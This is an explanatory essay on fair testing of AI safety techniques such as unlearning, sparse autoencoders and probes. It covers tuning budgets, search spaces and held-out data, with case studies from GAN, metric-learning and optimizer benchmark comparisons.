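# When a Safety Technique Has Been Tested Fairly Enough to Abandon It

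## What it means to test a safety technique and to give it up

AI safety researchers develop techniques for making AI systems less likely to cause harm, or easier to understand. A technique is a general idea, such as training a model to lose its knowledge of chemical weapons, rather than a particular piece of code that implements it. The field has more ideas than it has people and computers to work on them, so laboratories, funders and individual researchers regularly have to decide which to drop. They decide mostly by experiment. Experts still disagree about how well the existing techniques work. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that technical safeguards can reduce specific vulnerabilities but that their overall effectiveness remains uncertain.

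The experiments can be hard to interpret because their results can depend on a single training setting, as a small case from October 2026 shows. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of unlearning, which means training a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. One method, KL Min, pushes the model away from its old answers on the material to forget and penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour elsewhere. Another, RMU, pushes the model's internal signals towards a random pattern when the unwanted material comes up and holds them steady otherwise. The paper tested both on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures, and gave both the same learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model. At a rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min, which looked entirely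 ineffective, but at 0.00005 KL Min outperformed RMU by a wide margin.

Both comparisons tested the same two methods. A researcher who had run only the first would have had seemingly good grounds for dropping KL Min. With only the second, they would have ranked RMU well behind KL Min, though they wouldn't have called RMU useless.

### The parts of a comparison

The task in this case is to make a model forget some things, such as certain landmarks, and remember others. Questions about the first group make up the forget set, and questions about the second make up the retain set. The metric is the average score on the retain set minus the average score on the forget set, so a model that gets 70% on the retain set and 10% on the forget set scores 60. An untouched model that knows both groups equally well scores zero, but so does a model too badly damaged to answer anything. You therefore can't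 tell from a zero alone whether the training was too weak or too strong.

A technique's score of 60 means little until researchers compare it with the score of a baseline, a simpler or older method. They usually want to report the difference between the two scores, so careless handling of the baseline distorts the result as much as careless handling of the technique.

Both methods have hyperparameters, which someone chooses before the run and the method does not learn from the data. The learning rate is one, and RMU's also include the layer of the network where it acts and how hard it pushes there. The search space is the set of hyperparameters that a team allows to vary, along with the range it draws values from for each. The tuning budget is the number of settings the team tries, or the compute or human time it spends trying them. A reader who was shown only one of the two learning rates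 would see a tuning budget of one setting per method.

Chance also affects the score, for instance through the order of the training examples. A random seed fixes such choices, so repeating a run with other seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. Chew and colleagues used a single seed, 42, so they did not measure how much chance contributed to their reversal. Chance alone would be unlikely to explain a clear win in one direction and a wide win in the other, however.

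The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, sorts data by what each portion helps to choose. Learning uses training data to adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, every few milliseconds or seconds. Researchers use validation data to choose hyperparameters over minutes or days. Test data stand in for the conditions the method will eventually face, and whole fields use them to choose between approaches over months and years.

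Test data are useful only while they are held out, meaning that nobody has used them to train the method or choose its settings. A model trained to forget Tokyo Tower using five photographs may have learned only to fail on those five, so it must be tested on new ones. Leakage occurs when information from the final test enters development. Mucsányi and colleagues count it as leakage even if a researcher just looks through the test images before picking a setting. They add that anyone who compares methods on a public test set is using it to make a choice, so a field can slow leakage from its test sets but never stop it.

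The same textbook says that methods cannot be compared fairly if they were developed with unequal resources, and it counts the engineers' skill as one of those resources. If an inventor spends a month tuning a new technique but runs the baseline once on its default settings, the comparison is unfair even if every reported number is correct.

### Four techniques

Much of the argument over fair testing in safety research concerns four techniques. Three work with a model's activations, the lists of numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

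A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite those activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. A sentence about a suspension bridge might activate a few dozen of the many thousands of features, including one for bridges.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as harmful intent. A researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless requests and fits a weighted sum of those activations that is high for the harmful requests. A developer can use the probe to flag a request for a poison recipe before the model starts to respond.

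Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. If one direction in the activations separates polite text from rude text, adding that direction should make the replies more polite without retraining. An SAE feature can supply the direction, so researchers often test SAEs and steering together.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets two goals for unlearning. The model should no longer show the unwanted knowledge, and it should do as well as before on everything unrelated. For example, a developer might want a chemistry assistant that cannot outline a route to a nerve agent but can still help a student with homework.

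### What a bad score counts against

Strictly speaking, KL Min's poor result at the lower learning rate applies to one implementation, which is one algorithm with one set of hyperparameters, tested on one model and one collection of questions. Whether it also counts against unlearning in general depends on what else might have caused the poor result.

Philosophers of science knew this problem well before machine learning ran into it. Imre Lakatos held that scientists never test a central idea by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, Newton's laws alone say nothing about what will appear in the night sky. An astronomer has to add assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are and how fast they move. In outline the logic of a failed test is:

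- If the core idea and the auxiliary assumptions are all true, we should observe O.
- We do not observe O.
- So the core idea and the auxiliary assumptions are not all true.

For unlearning, the core idea is that further training can remove knowledge from a model. The auxiliary assumptions are that the learning rate was suitable, the examples covered the knowledge, the metric could detect that the knowledge was gone, and the code had no bug. A low score shows that the core idea or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. Copernicus's astronomy was in the same position for nearly three centuries. If the Earth circles the Sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the farther ones, but nobody could detect the shift until 1838 because the instruments were too coarse.

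Evidence against a technique therefore has to come from tests that vary the assumptions by trying several algorithms, each properly tuned, on more than one model. The task matters too, so anyone claiming that unlearning fails should specify the task. Barez and colleagues consider unlearning most viable for privacy, where the aim is to remove particular identifiable records, and much less viable for controlling what a model can do.

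A research programme is broader still, a series of attempts over years that share a core idea. SAEs belong to a programme that tries to understand networks by breaking their activations into meaningful parts, and if SAEs disappoint, another way of breaking up activations may replace them. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its successive versions predict unexpected things and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. No single experiment can settle which kind a programme is, because the judgment depends on its track record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that, in Lakatos's view, even a degenerating programme can recover.

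This is generous to advocates, who can always blame the learning rate. But anyone can check this excuse, because if the rate was at fault, a better one should give a good score on held-out data. KL Min passed that check. An advocate who has blamed the settings five times and never produced the good score has a much weaker case.

### Three decisions called "abandoning"

When a laboratory says it has abandoned a technique, it may mean that it will not deploy the technique, will not fund more work on it, or believes the idea cannot work. According to Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, the philosopher Larry Laudan drew a related distinction in 1977 between accepting a theory, which means treating it "as if it were true", and pursuing it, which means judging that it deserves further work.

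A decision not to deploy a technique rests on evidence about how its current version performs on the system it would protect, under the conditions it would meet there. A company can turn down a linear probe because it raises too many false alarms on that company's traffic, without concluding anything about probes in general. Because developers often layer safeguards, a technique with a mediocre score can still be worth deploying if it fails on different occasions from the others. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) distinguishes failure modes that many techniques share from those specific to a narrow family, and treats the shared ones as much more worrying. For example, two safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same attacks.

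Deciding to stop funding a technique requires a forecast. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) treats the decision as weighing what further work might yield, and how likely it is to succeed, against its cost and what the same effort could achieve elsewhere. On this view, a team can reasonably stop work on a technique that works because another offers more for the same time, or continue with one that has failed every test so far. The paper also allows looser reasoning, such as analogies and rules of thumb, for this decision than for accepting a claim. One of its examples is the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists expected to be highly informative whether they found the particle or excluded it. A safety experiment is informative either way only if the team tunes the technique well enough for a low score to rule something out.

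The claim that an idea cannot work covers implementations nobody has built yet, so no number of failed runs can establish it. Establishing it takes an argument about the mechanism. Barez and colleagues offer one for unlearning, which is that a model that has lost a particular synthesis route may rebuild it from harmless chemistry that it kept. Better tuning alone does not answer this argument, because the argument does not depend on the learning rate. They conclude only that unlearning cannot be a complete solution for controlling capabilities, so it could still be a partial one.

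In conversation, "we stopped working on it" easily turns into "it doesn't work". A modest forecast and a better alternative may be enough to justify stopping work on a technique, but concluding that it doesn't work requires much more evidence.

### The two errors and their costs

An unfair test can lead researchers to a false negative, where they conclude that a technique fails although a fair test would have shown that it works, or to a false positive, where they conclude that it works although a fair test would have shown no advantage. One bad comparison can produce both errors. A researcher who saw only the results at the lower learning rate and rejected KL Min would have reached a false negative about KL Min and a false positive about RMU's superiority.

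Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed effects with animal studies of dioxin, a pollutant suspected of causing cancer. If toxicologists require a larger difference between exposed and unexposed animals before they conclude that dioxin is harmful, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. They can reduce both errors only with a better test, such as one with more animals. In machine learning, fairer tuning improves a test in this way. A stricter statistical threshold does not, and neither do extra seeds, since a method with an unsuitable learning rate can fail on every seed.

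In safety work, a false negative means losing a useful tool. The mistake tends to go unnoticed, because once people stop working on a technique, nobody is left to run the test that would expose it. A false positive leads people to trust a technique that doesn't work. A developer who believes that unlearning has removed a model's knowledge of pathogens may publish the model's weights, which no one can then recall, and someone may restore the knowledge with a little further training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

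How sure one should be depends on what each mistake would cost. The philosopher Carl Hempel, whose account Douglas builds on, treated rules for accepting a hypothesis as a kind of decision rule, and a simple version fits here. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the technique works. Let *L* be the loss from dropping a technique that works and *T* the loss from relying on one that does not. Keeping the technique has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*T* and dropping it an expected cost of *pL*, so keeping it is better when

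*p* > *T* / (*T* + *L*).

If trusting a technique that fails would be nine times as bad as giving up one that works, the technique should be more than 90% likely to work before anyone relies on it. The threshold for funding three more months of research can be much lower, because a wrong guess loses only three months' work. If a working tool would be worth nine times that, a 10% chance is enough to break even. A team that gives the technique a 30% chance of working can therefore refuse to deploy it and keep funding it without contradiction. Real teams can only guess roughly at these quantities, but the two thresholds are far enough apart that this can hold even if the guesses are quite inaccurate.

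Some philosophers, including Ernan McMullin, answer that scientists should report the evidence and leave such weighing to whoever uses it. Others confine the problem to policy advice and perhaps to science done in a hurry. *Inductive Risk* criticises this reading as too limited, but even so the problem would still apply to much safety testing. Douglas replies to McMullin that scientists take risks of error long before they announce a conclusion, when they choose methods and decide which data to count, and that the public never sees those choices. The range of learning rates in an unlearning experiment is one such choice, and whoever sets it makes one of the two errors more likely, usually without meaning to.

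## How the number of tuning trials decides which method wins

Whoever runs a comparison chooses how many settings to try, as well as their range. Researchers usually report the best score they found, and the best of a hundred trials tends to be higher than the best of five, even for the same method.

### The best of *n* trials

Suppose a researcher picks each setting at random from the search space, trains a model with it and records the score. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one trial scores at most *x*. The best of *n* trials scores at most *x* only if every one of them does. If the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply, so

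P(best of *n* trials ≤ *x*) = *F*(*x*)ⁿ.

For any score *x* that the method sometimes beats, *F*(*x*) is below 1, so *F*(*x*)ⁿ shrinks as *n* grows. Each extra trial therefore makes the best score more likely to exceed *x*. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives the average best score from *F*(*x*)ⁿ.

Take two methods that are identical except in name, with scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. The average best score then depends only on the number of trials:

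| Trials | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 75.8 |
| 20 | 79.3 |
| 100 | 82.5 |

If a team gives its new method 100 tuning trials and an equally good baseline 5, the new method will lead by almost seven points on average. The highest of the 105 scores is equally likely to come from any trial, so the new method wins with probability 100/105, or about 95%. Another team using the same budgets will probably get the same winner, so a successful replication doesn't show that the new method is better.

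The meaning of the 82.5 depends on why the scores vary. If some settings are really better than others, the new method can reach 82.5, and the only mistake is to think that the baseline can't. If the variation comes from random seeds, the winning setting was lucky and will score about 70 when rerun. Most real cases mix the two, so careful teams rerun the winning setting with fresh seeds and score it on held-out data.

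The gains also slow down. Going from 1 trial to 5 adds 5.8 points, and the next 95 trials add another 6.7. The comparison is therefore most distorted when one method gets hardly any tuning.

### When a technique works in few of its settings

In that example, even one trial gives a rough idea of what the method can do. A team deciding whether to abandon a technique may face a harder case, where most settings fail completely and a few work well.

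If a technique works in 2% of the settings in its search space, one random trial misses with probability 0.98, and twenty all miss with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About two in three teams that each ran twenty trials would therefore find no working setting, and if those teams compared results, they would take each other's failures as confirmation that the technique doesn't work.

To have a probability *c* of at least one hit when a fraction *p* of settings work, a team needs

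*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

trials. For *p* = 2%, that is 35 trials for an even chance and 149 for a 95% chance. If each trial occupies a machine for a day, 149 trials take it five months, so it is easy to see why people stop at twenty.

By the same formula, if at least 14% of the settings worked, twenty trials would find a working one at least 95% of the time. Twenty failures are therefore decent evidence that a technique doesn't work under a broad range of settings, but only weak evidence that it doesn't work under a narrow one. A technique with a narrow range may still be worth having, because a developer needs only one good setting, but it will take more work to set up on each new model if the good setting changes.

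These figures assume that trials are random and independent, and that a working setting scores well every time it is tried. Ten small variations on a first guess aren't independent, because they will mostly succeed or fail together. People also rarely search at random. They adjust after each result, which can be much faster than random search if scores improve gradually toward the good region. But if every failing setting gets the same score, they can't tell from the results which way to adjust. The 2% is also the share of working settings in a particular search space. If the space contains none, no number of trials will find one.

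### Image generators under equal budgets

The best-known test of these effects in machine learning concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. After the original 2014 paper, researchers proposed many variants, most of which changed the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Researchers did not agree on which variant was best.

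*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GANs, including the two versions from the original GAN paper, and a variational autoencoder, another kind of image generator. It used four standard datasets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), objects (CIFAR-10) and celebrities' faces (CelebA). Nearly all the models shared one network architecture. On each dataset, the team tried 100 random settings from wide ranges for each model, then retrained the model at its best setting 50 times with different random seeds. In a smaller version, the team tried 50 settings per model from narrower ranges, chosen using the results on Fashion-MNIST. Repeating all this would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor of the time.

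The score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between an existing image classifier's internal activations on real images and its activations on generated ones. A lower FID is better. FID penalises a generator that leaves out whole categories of image, but it can't detect one that has memorised its training data.

To estimate the average best FID at each budget up to 100, Lucic and colleagues drew that many runs from their 100 and repeated the draw 5,000 times. No model was clearly ahead at every budget. A model that did badly at equal budgets could beat a better one if it got more trials, and at small budgets the scores varied too much to rank the models with statistical significance. Using the inventors' recommended settings would not have solved the problem. With its recommended settings, the variant WGAN had an FID of 97.9 on CelebA, compared with an average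 of 41.3 after the search.

Average FIDs for four of the models, after tuning, were:

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN (2014) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

The team concluded that most of the models could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that it had found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. The claim about similar scores seems too strong for these numbers. On CelebA, WGAN-GP led the non-saturating GAN by 25 points, while reruns with new seeds typically varied by 1 to 3. WGAN had a lower average than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, although the difference on MNIST was negligible. The results better support the claim that the ranking changes with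 the budget and the dataset. Across datasets, WGAN-GP went from the best model on CelebA to the worst GAN on MNIST. The team also used the test images both to choose settings and to report scores, so these figures don't come from held-out data.

### Plotting the best score against the budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, replaced the repeated resampling with a direct calculation. They called the result expected validation performance, meaning the average best validation score that a team would get from *n* random trials. It requires no training beyond the search that the team has already done. With *N* recorded scores in rising order, *v*₁ to *v*_N, the estimate is

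Σ *v*ᵢ × [(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ].

The part in square brackets is the probability that *v*ᵢ is the highest of *n* draws from the recorded scores. If a team has recorded scores of 60, 70 and 80, the weights for two draws are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the expected best score is 74.4. Plotting the estimate for every *n* up to *N* gives a curve that starts at the average score and rises towards the best one.

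One method can lead after a few tuning trials and another after many. Suppose method A's scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, while method B's have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 5. If we compare the best score from each method, A leads by 5 points on average with one trial each and by about 1.5 with five. The two are level at about 13 trials, and with a hundred B is 2.5 points ahead. Someone who stopped at five trials would drop the method that does better with more tuning.

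Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing when they sorted sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. They ran 50 random tuning trials each for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that here works from word counts, and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets up to about 10 trials, and the neural network led after that. The difference was small, with a best accuracy of 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network.

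The tuning budget can also be measured in time. One training run took about 1.6 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the neural network on a graphics card, so ten runs of the network took about as long as 250 of logistic regression. In another experiment, the team compared ways of supplying a text classifier with information about words. Below about two hours of total training, simple word vectors called GloVe did best. Between about six hours and a day, it was best to use representations from ELMo, a pretrained language model, and leave ELMo unchanged. With ten days, it was better to train ELMo further as well. An earlier paper had recommended leaving ELMo unchanged, but the new results supported this only for the middle budgets.

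Dodge and colleagues argue that when two methods have had different tuning budgets, a win by the method with the smaller budget stands, since further trials can only raise its best score. If the method with the larger budget won, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. By this rule, a safety technique that loses after ten trials to a baseline with a thousand has not had a fair test. One that loses after a thousand trials to a baseline on default settings has done badly despite having the larger budget, at least on that task and in that search space.

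Readers could seldom apply the rule, because most papers left out the numbers. In a random sample of fifty experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Researchers can sometimes estimate a missing budget afterwards. Dodge and colleagues reran four models from a paper on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest baseline needed about 2 trials to reach its published score, and the paper's own new model needed about 20. This suggests the baselines had received too little tuning. With more tuning, all four models improved substantially on their published scores.

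Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the curve's estimate is too low on average for any budget above one trial. The formula allows the same recorded run to appear more than once among the *n* draws, and a duplicate can't raise the maximum. In the example with scores of 60, 70 and 80, the three possible pairs of different runs have maxima of 70, 80 and 80, which average 76.7, while the formula gave 74.4. Averaging the maximum over all sets of *n* different runs removes the bias.

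The error can be large enough to change a ranking. In simulations based on real results from sorting news documents by topic, Tang and colleagues compared a simple network with an LSTM, which reads text word by word and is harder to tune. The LSTM was truly better at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, but estimates from 25 recorded runs were, on average, worse for the LSTM than for the simple network. The usual 95% error bars, drawn by resampling the recorded runs, contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20. Lucic and colleagues had used the same kind of resampling, so the uncertainty in their GAN curves was probably greater than it looked.

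A small sample is unreliable even after the bias is removed. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took different samples of 25 trials from the same news-document data and got opposite answers about whether the LSTM ever overtook the simple network. Switching between the biased and unbiased formulas made little difference by comparison. Lourie and colleagues propose a confidence band for the entire curve. A 95% band, for example, contains the whole true curve 95% of the time. If two bands overlap heavily, the comparison needs more trials before anyone picks a winner.

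### Fourteen years of metric learning

The GAN study mostly showed that the algorithms differed less than people thought. In metric learning, uneven testing made it look as if the field had progressed rapidly for years.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a person can submit a photo of a bird and get back others of the same species. The classic loss functions are the contrastive loss, which works on pairs of images, and the triplet loss, which trains the network to place an image closer to one of its own kind than to one of another kind. Newer papers often reported relative gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

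*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced much of the gain to how papers handled their baselines. Some of the low baseline scores seemed to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only a tiny fraction of the pairs and triplets available in each batch of images. The code also set the triplet loss's main hyperparameter, the margin, to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the baselines themselves. Some also gave their own method a better starting network. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 found a matching image first 48.7% of the time on CUB200, a standard set of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for the older GoogleNet.

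Most of the papers had no validation data either, and reported the highest test-set accuracy from checks made at intervals during training. This is the best-of-*n* effect again, with each check as another draw, and it inflates the winner's score even if nobody changes a hyperparameter.

Musgrave and colleagues ran their own comparison of 13 loss functions, using the same network and image processing on three datasets. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting. Each round used four-fold cross-validation, in which they split the training categories into four parts and measured accuracy on each part after training on the other three. They did not use the test categories in the search. They then trained ten times with each loss's best settings and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals.

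Under these conditions, the steep rise from 2006 to 2019 almost disappeared. On CUB200, the contrastive loss from 2006 ranked a correct match first for 68.1% of images, the highest figure of any loss. On photographs of cars it reached 81.8%, against 85.5% for CosFace, a 2018 loss designed for face recognition. On product photographs it reached 73.1%, against 76.2% for the best newer loss. These gaps of three or four points are well outside the confidence intervals, so the field had made some progress, though very little compared with its claims. The papers had produced false positives for many new losses and, in effect, a false negative for an old one.

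Two other teams reran the field's methods at about the same time, and they did not entirely agree. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019) compared 12 methods using a grid search, which tries combinations of values from a fixed list. Several older methods did far better than their published scores. One that optimises how images cluster rose from 58.1% to 73.3% on the car photographs. But large gaps remained between methods. On the same photographs, the best method, a loss called proxy-softmax, reached 77.0%, while the "semi-hard" triplet loss, which concentrates on moderately difficult triplets, reached only 60.9%. The team concluded that comparing new methods with the semi-hard loss had become pointless.

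Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, compared 14 objectives and found much smaller differences in performance than the literature implied. They ran small grid searches around the originally published values and averaged five runs. On CUB200, the objectives scored between about 59.6% and 63.1%, each with its usual or best way of choosing training examples. The way of choosing examples mattered more than the objective. The triplet loss scored 58.5% with random triplets, 60.1% with semi-hard ones and 62.9%, almost level with the best objective, with a scheme that picks images across a wide range of distances. Fehérvári and colleagues therefore had good evidence against the semi-hard version, but extending their verdict to triplet losses in general would have been a mistake.

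Two careful comparisons ranked the margin loss, a relative of the contrastive loss, very differently. Roth and colleagues found it one of the two best objectives on average, while Musgrave and colleagues found it among the weakest on the bird and product datasets. Only Roth's team had combined it with the wide-range scheme for choosing examples, and the two teams also used different networks. Musgrave's team criticised both of the other comparisons for not addressing tuning on test data, and Roth's for searching only near the published values. Musgrave's own search was similarly limited, because the team fixed the main network's learning rate for every loss after a small set of experiments. Any loss that needed a different rate was therefore at a disadvantage.

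Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that the metric-learning episode used up more than four years of research effort, and they list evaluation failures in eight other areas, not all of them about tuning. They also describe a comparison of image classifiers in which newer loss functions beat the standard one when it used its default settings. Once the standard loss was tuned, the newer ones performed about the same or worse. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) applies the expected-best formula to optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters.

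### Advantages that survive tuning, and the question of scale

These rankings are out of date because image generation has moved to much larger networks and largely from GANs to other kinds of model. Nobody choosing a method today should rely on FIDs from 2017. The study may also have been too small to be fair to the newer GANs, since a better loss function might make little difference in a small network on small pictures but a large difference at scale. Lucic and colleagues acknowledged that more complex, higher-resolution data might require far more parameters, and that this might widen the gaps between methods. Their experiments can't settle this because they used only one network architecture.

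The metric-learning studies contain some evidence that scale affects how methods compare, though it points in both directions. A loss called FastAP was among the weakest in the main comparison by Musgrave and colleagues, who trained on batches of 32 images, but it caught up with the rest on CUB200 with batches of 256. A team that could run only small batches would have rejected it, and more tuning trials could not have fixed the problem. In the experiments by Roth and colleagues, on the other hand, the objectives performed differently when the network described each image with few numbers and seemed to converge when it used 512. So a tie or a lead at small scale may not hold at large scale.

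Tuning can also distort beliefs about scale. Lourie and colleagues, for example, blame badly managed hyperparameters for the belief that a language model's size should grow faster than its training data.

Some improvements do survive a fair comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared the language model DeBERTaV3 with its predecessor, DeBERTa, using 48 random trials on a task in which the model judges how two sentences relate. The 80% confidence bands did not overlap for a substantial part of the curve, and the team found strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 was better at every tuning budget. It reached high accuracy after only two to six trials, so someone with little computing power could have learned that it was the better model.

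More recent work tries to predict what further tuning would bring. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, argue that, close to the best settings, a model's average loss behaves like a smooth bowl. If the best achievable loss is *y*\* and there is no random noise, the share of random settings with a loss of at most *y* is proportional to

(*y* − *y*\*)^(*d*/2),

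where *d* is the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly how many directions in the search space really affect the result. Halving the remaining distance to the best loss makes suitable settings twice as rare if *d* is 2, and eight times as rare if *d* is 6. A technique with many sensitive settings therefore needs many more trials to get equally close to its best, and on an equal budget it will look worse than it is.

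To test the theory, the team trained 1,024 models in each of three cases: a small language model, DeBERTaV3 on the sentence task, and an image classifier. After they allowed for random noise between runs, the predicted pattern fitted closely across a third to a half of the search space. They then used only 48 trials from each case to forecast the rest of the curve. The central forecasts were mostly smoother versions of the older method's, but the confidence bands were much narrower. With such a forecast, a team that has run 48 trials can judge whether another hundred are likely to be worth running.

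The forecast needs search ranges that contain the best settings, and some trials already in the well-behaved region around those settings. If a technique works in 2% of its search space, a team with twenty failed trials would usually have none in that region to fit.

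## How the choice of settings to search changes the ranking

Two methods can get the same number of tuning trials and still be compared unfairly, because the choice of which hyperparameters to vary, and over what ranges, can favor one of them. If one method's good settings lie inside its search space and the other's lie outside, the first will probably win whether each gets twenty trials or two thousand.

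Much of the evidence on how the choice of settings to search changes the ranking comes from comparisons of optimizers. For some pairs, it can be proved that one optimizer must do at least as well as the other when both are perfectly tuned, so researchers can check their experimental rankings against a known answer.

### What an optimizer does

Training changes a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the parameters.

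The simplest rule is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. With *θ* for a parameter, *g* for its gradient and *η* for the learning rate, each step is

*θ* ← *θ* − *ηg*.

Momentum keeps a running total *v* of past gradients, shrinks it by a factor *γ* at each step, and moves the parameter along that total instead:

*v* ← *γv* + *g*

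*θ* ← *θ* − *ηv*.

Steps in a consistent direction build up, while steps that keep reversing mostly cancel out.

Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and another, *s*, of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the rule is

*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*s* ← *β*₂*s* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

*θ* ← *θ* − *αm* / (√*s* + *ε*),

where *α* is Adam's learning rate. Suppose one parameter's gradient is steady at 0.1 and another's at 0.001. SGD moves the first parameter a hundred times as far as the second. Adam divides each by its own typical size and moves both about equally far. Researchers call optimizers that rescale steps in this way adaptive. The small number *ε* is there to prevent division by zero, and most people leave it at 0.00000001.

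### When one optimizer contains another

Momentum with *γ* set to zero is the same as SGD, so the best momentum setting can't be worse than the best SGD setting.

Adam contains momentum too, though less obviously. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, proved this by letting *ε* grow very large. Set *β*₁ = *γ* and *α* = *εη*/(1 − *γ*). Adam's step is then

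*αm* / (√*s* + *ε*) = [*η*/(1 − *γ*)] × *m* / (√*s*/*ε* + 1).

As *ε* grows, √*s*/*ε* approaches zero and the step approaches *ηm*/(1 − *γ*). Both *m* and *v* start at zero and are updated with the same gradients, so *m* always equals (1 − *γ*)*v*, and the step approaches *ηv*, the same as in momentum. In the example with gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, an *ε* of 1,000 makes the divisors 1,000.1 and 1,000.001. Adam then divides the two parameters' steps by almost the same number, so the first parameter again moves about a hundred times as far as the second.

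One optimizer includes another if, for every setting of the second, some sequence of settings of the first gets as close as you like to the same steps. With unlimited tuning, the more general optimizer can then never do worse on the measure the researcher tunes for, but the number of trials this would take is unknown. The guarantee is also lost if a team leaves *ε* at its default, because it depends on the other settings of *ε*. Choi and colleagues therefore treat Adam with a fixed *ε* and Adam with a tunable *ε* as two different optimizers.

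The argument works for any method with an optional part. For example, an unlearning method that adds a penalty to an older method includes the older one, because the penalty's weight can be zero. If the new method scores clearly lower than the old one on the measure used for tuning, the search missed a setting at least as good as the old method, so the low score is only weak evidence about the penalty.

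### A gap that disappeared with more tuning

In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that adaptive methods such as Adam do worse than SGD on data outside the training set. Adam had lower validation accuracy than SGD on every task they tried. They tuned the learning rate and how it fell during training, but left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults.

Choi and colleagues used the code that Wilson's team had released to rerun one of these experiments, which trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When they searched only over the initial learning rate, as Wilson's team had, they also found that Adam and RMSProp, another adaptive method, had higher test error than SGD and momentum. They then also tuned *ε* for the adaptive methods and *γ* for momentum, using 24 trials per optimizer to find a suitable range and 16 more within it. All four optimizers reached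 nearly the same test error.

This result is less favourable to Adam than it sounds. The final search for Adam covered values of *ε* from a million to ten billion, which are so large that Adam is effectively momentum. The experiment removed the evidence that Adam is worse, but it didn't show that adaptive rescaling is harmless on this task. A second experiment is better evidence that it is harmless. Choi and colleagues used their own code, kept *ε* and the other settings at the values Wilson's team had used, and tuned only the learning rate's starting value and how it fell, and the gap disappeared again.

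They got a similar result with DeepOBS, a 2019 set of benchmarks. When only the learning rate was tuned, Adam did worse than momentum at classifying images from CIFAR-100, and SGD was slightly ahead of both at predicting the text of *War and Peace*. After a search over all the hyperparameters, Adam did best on both tasks, followed by momentum and then SGD, which is consistent with the inclusion argument.

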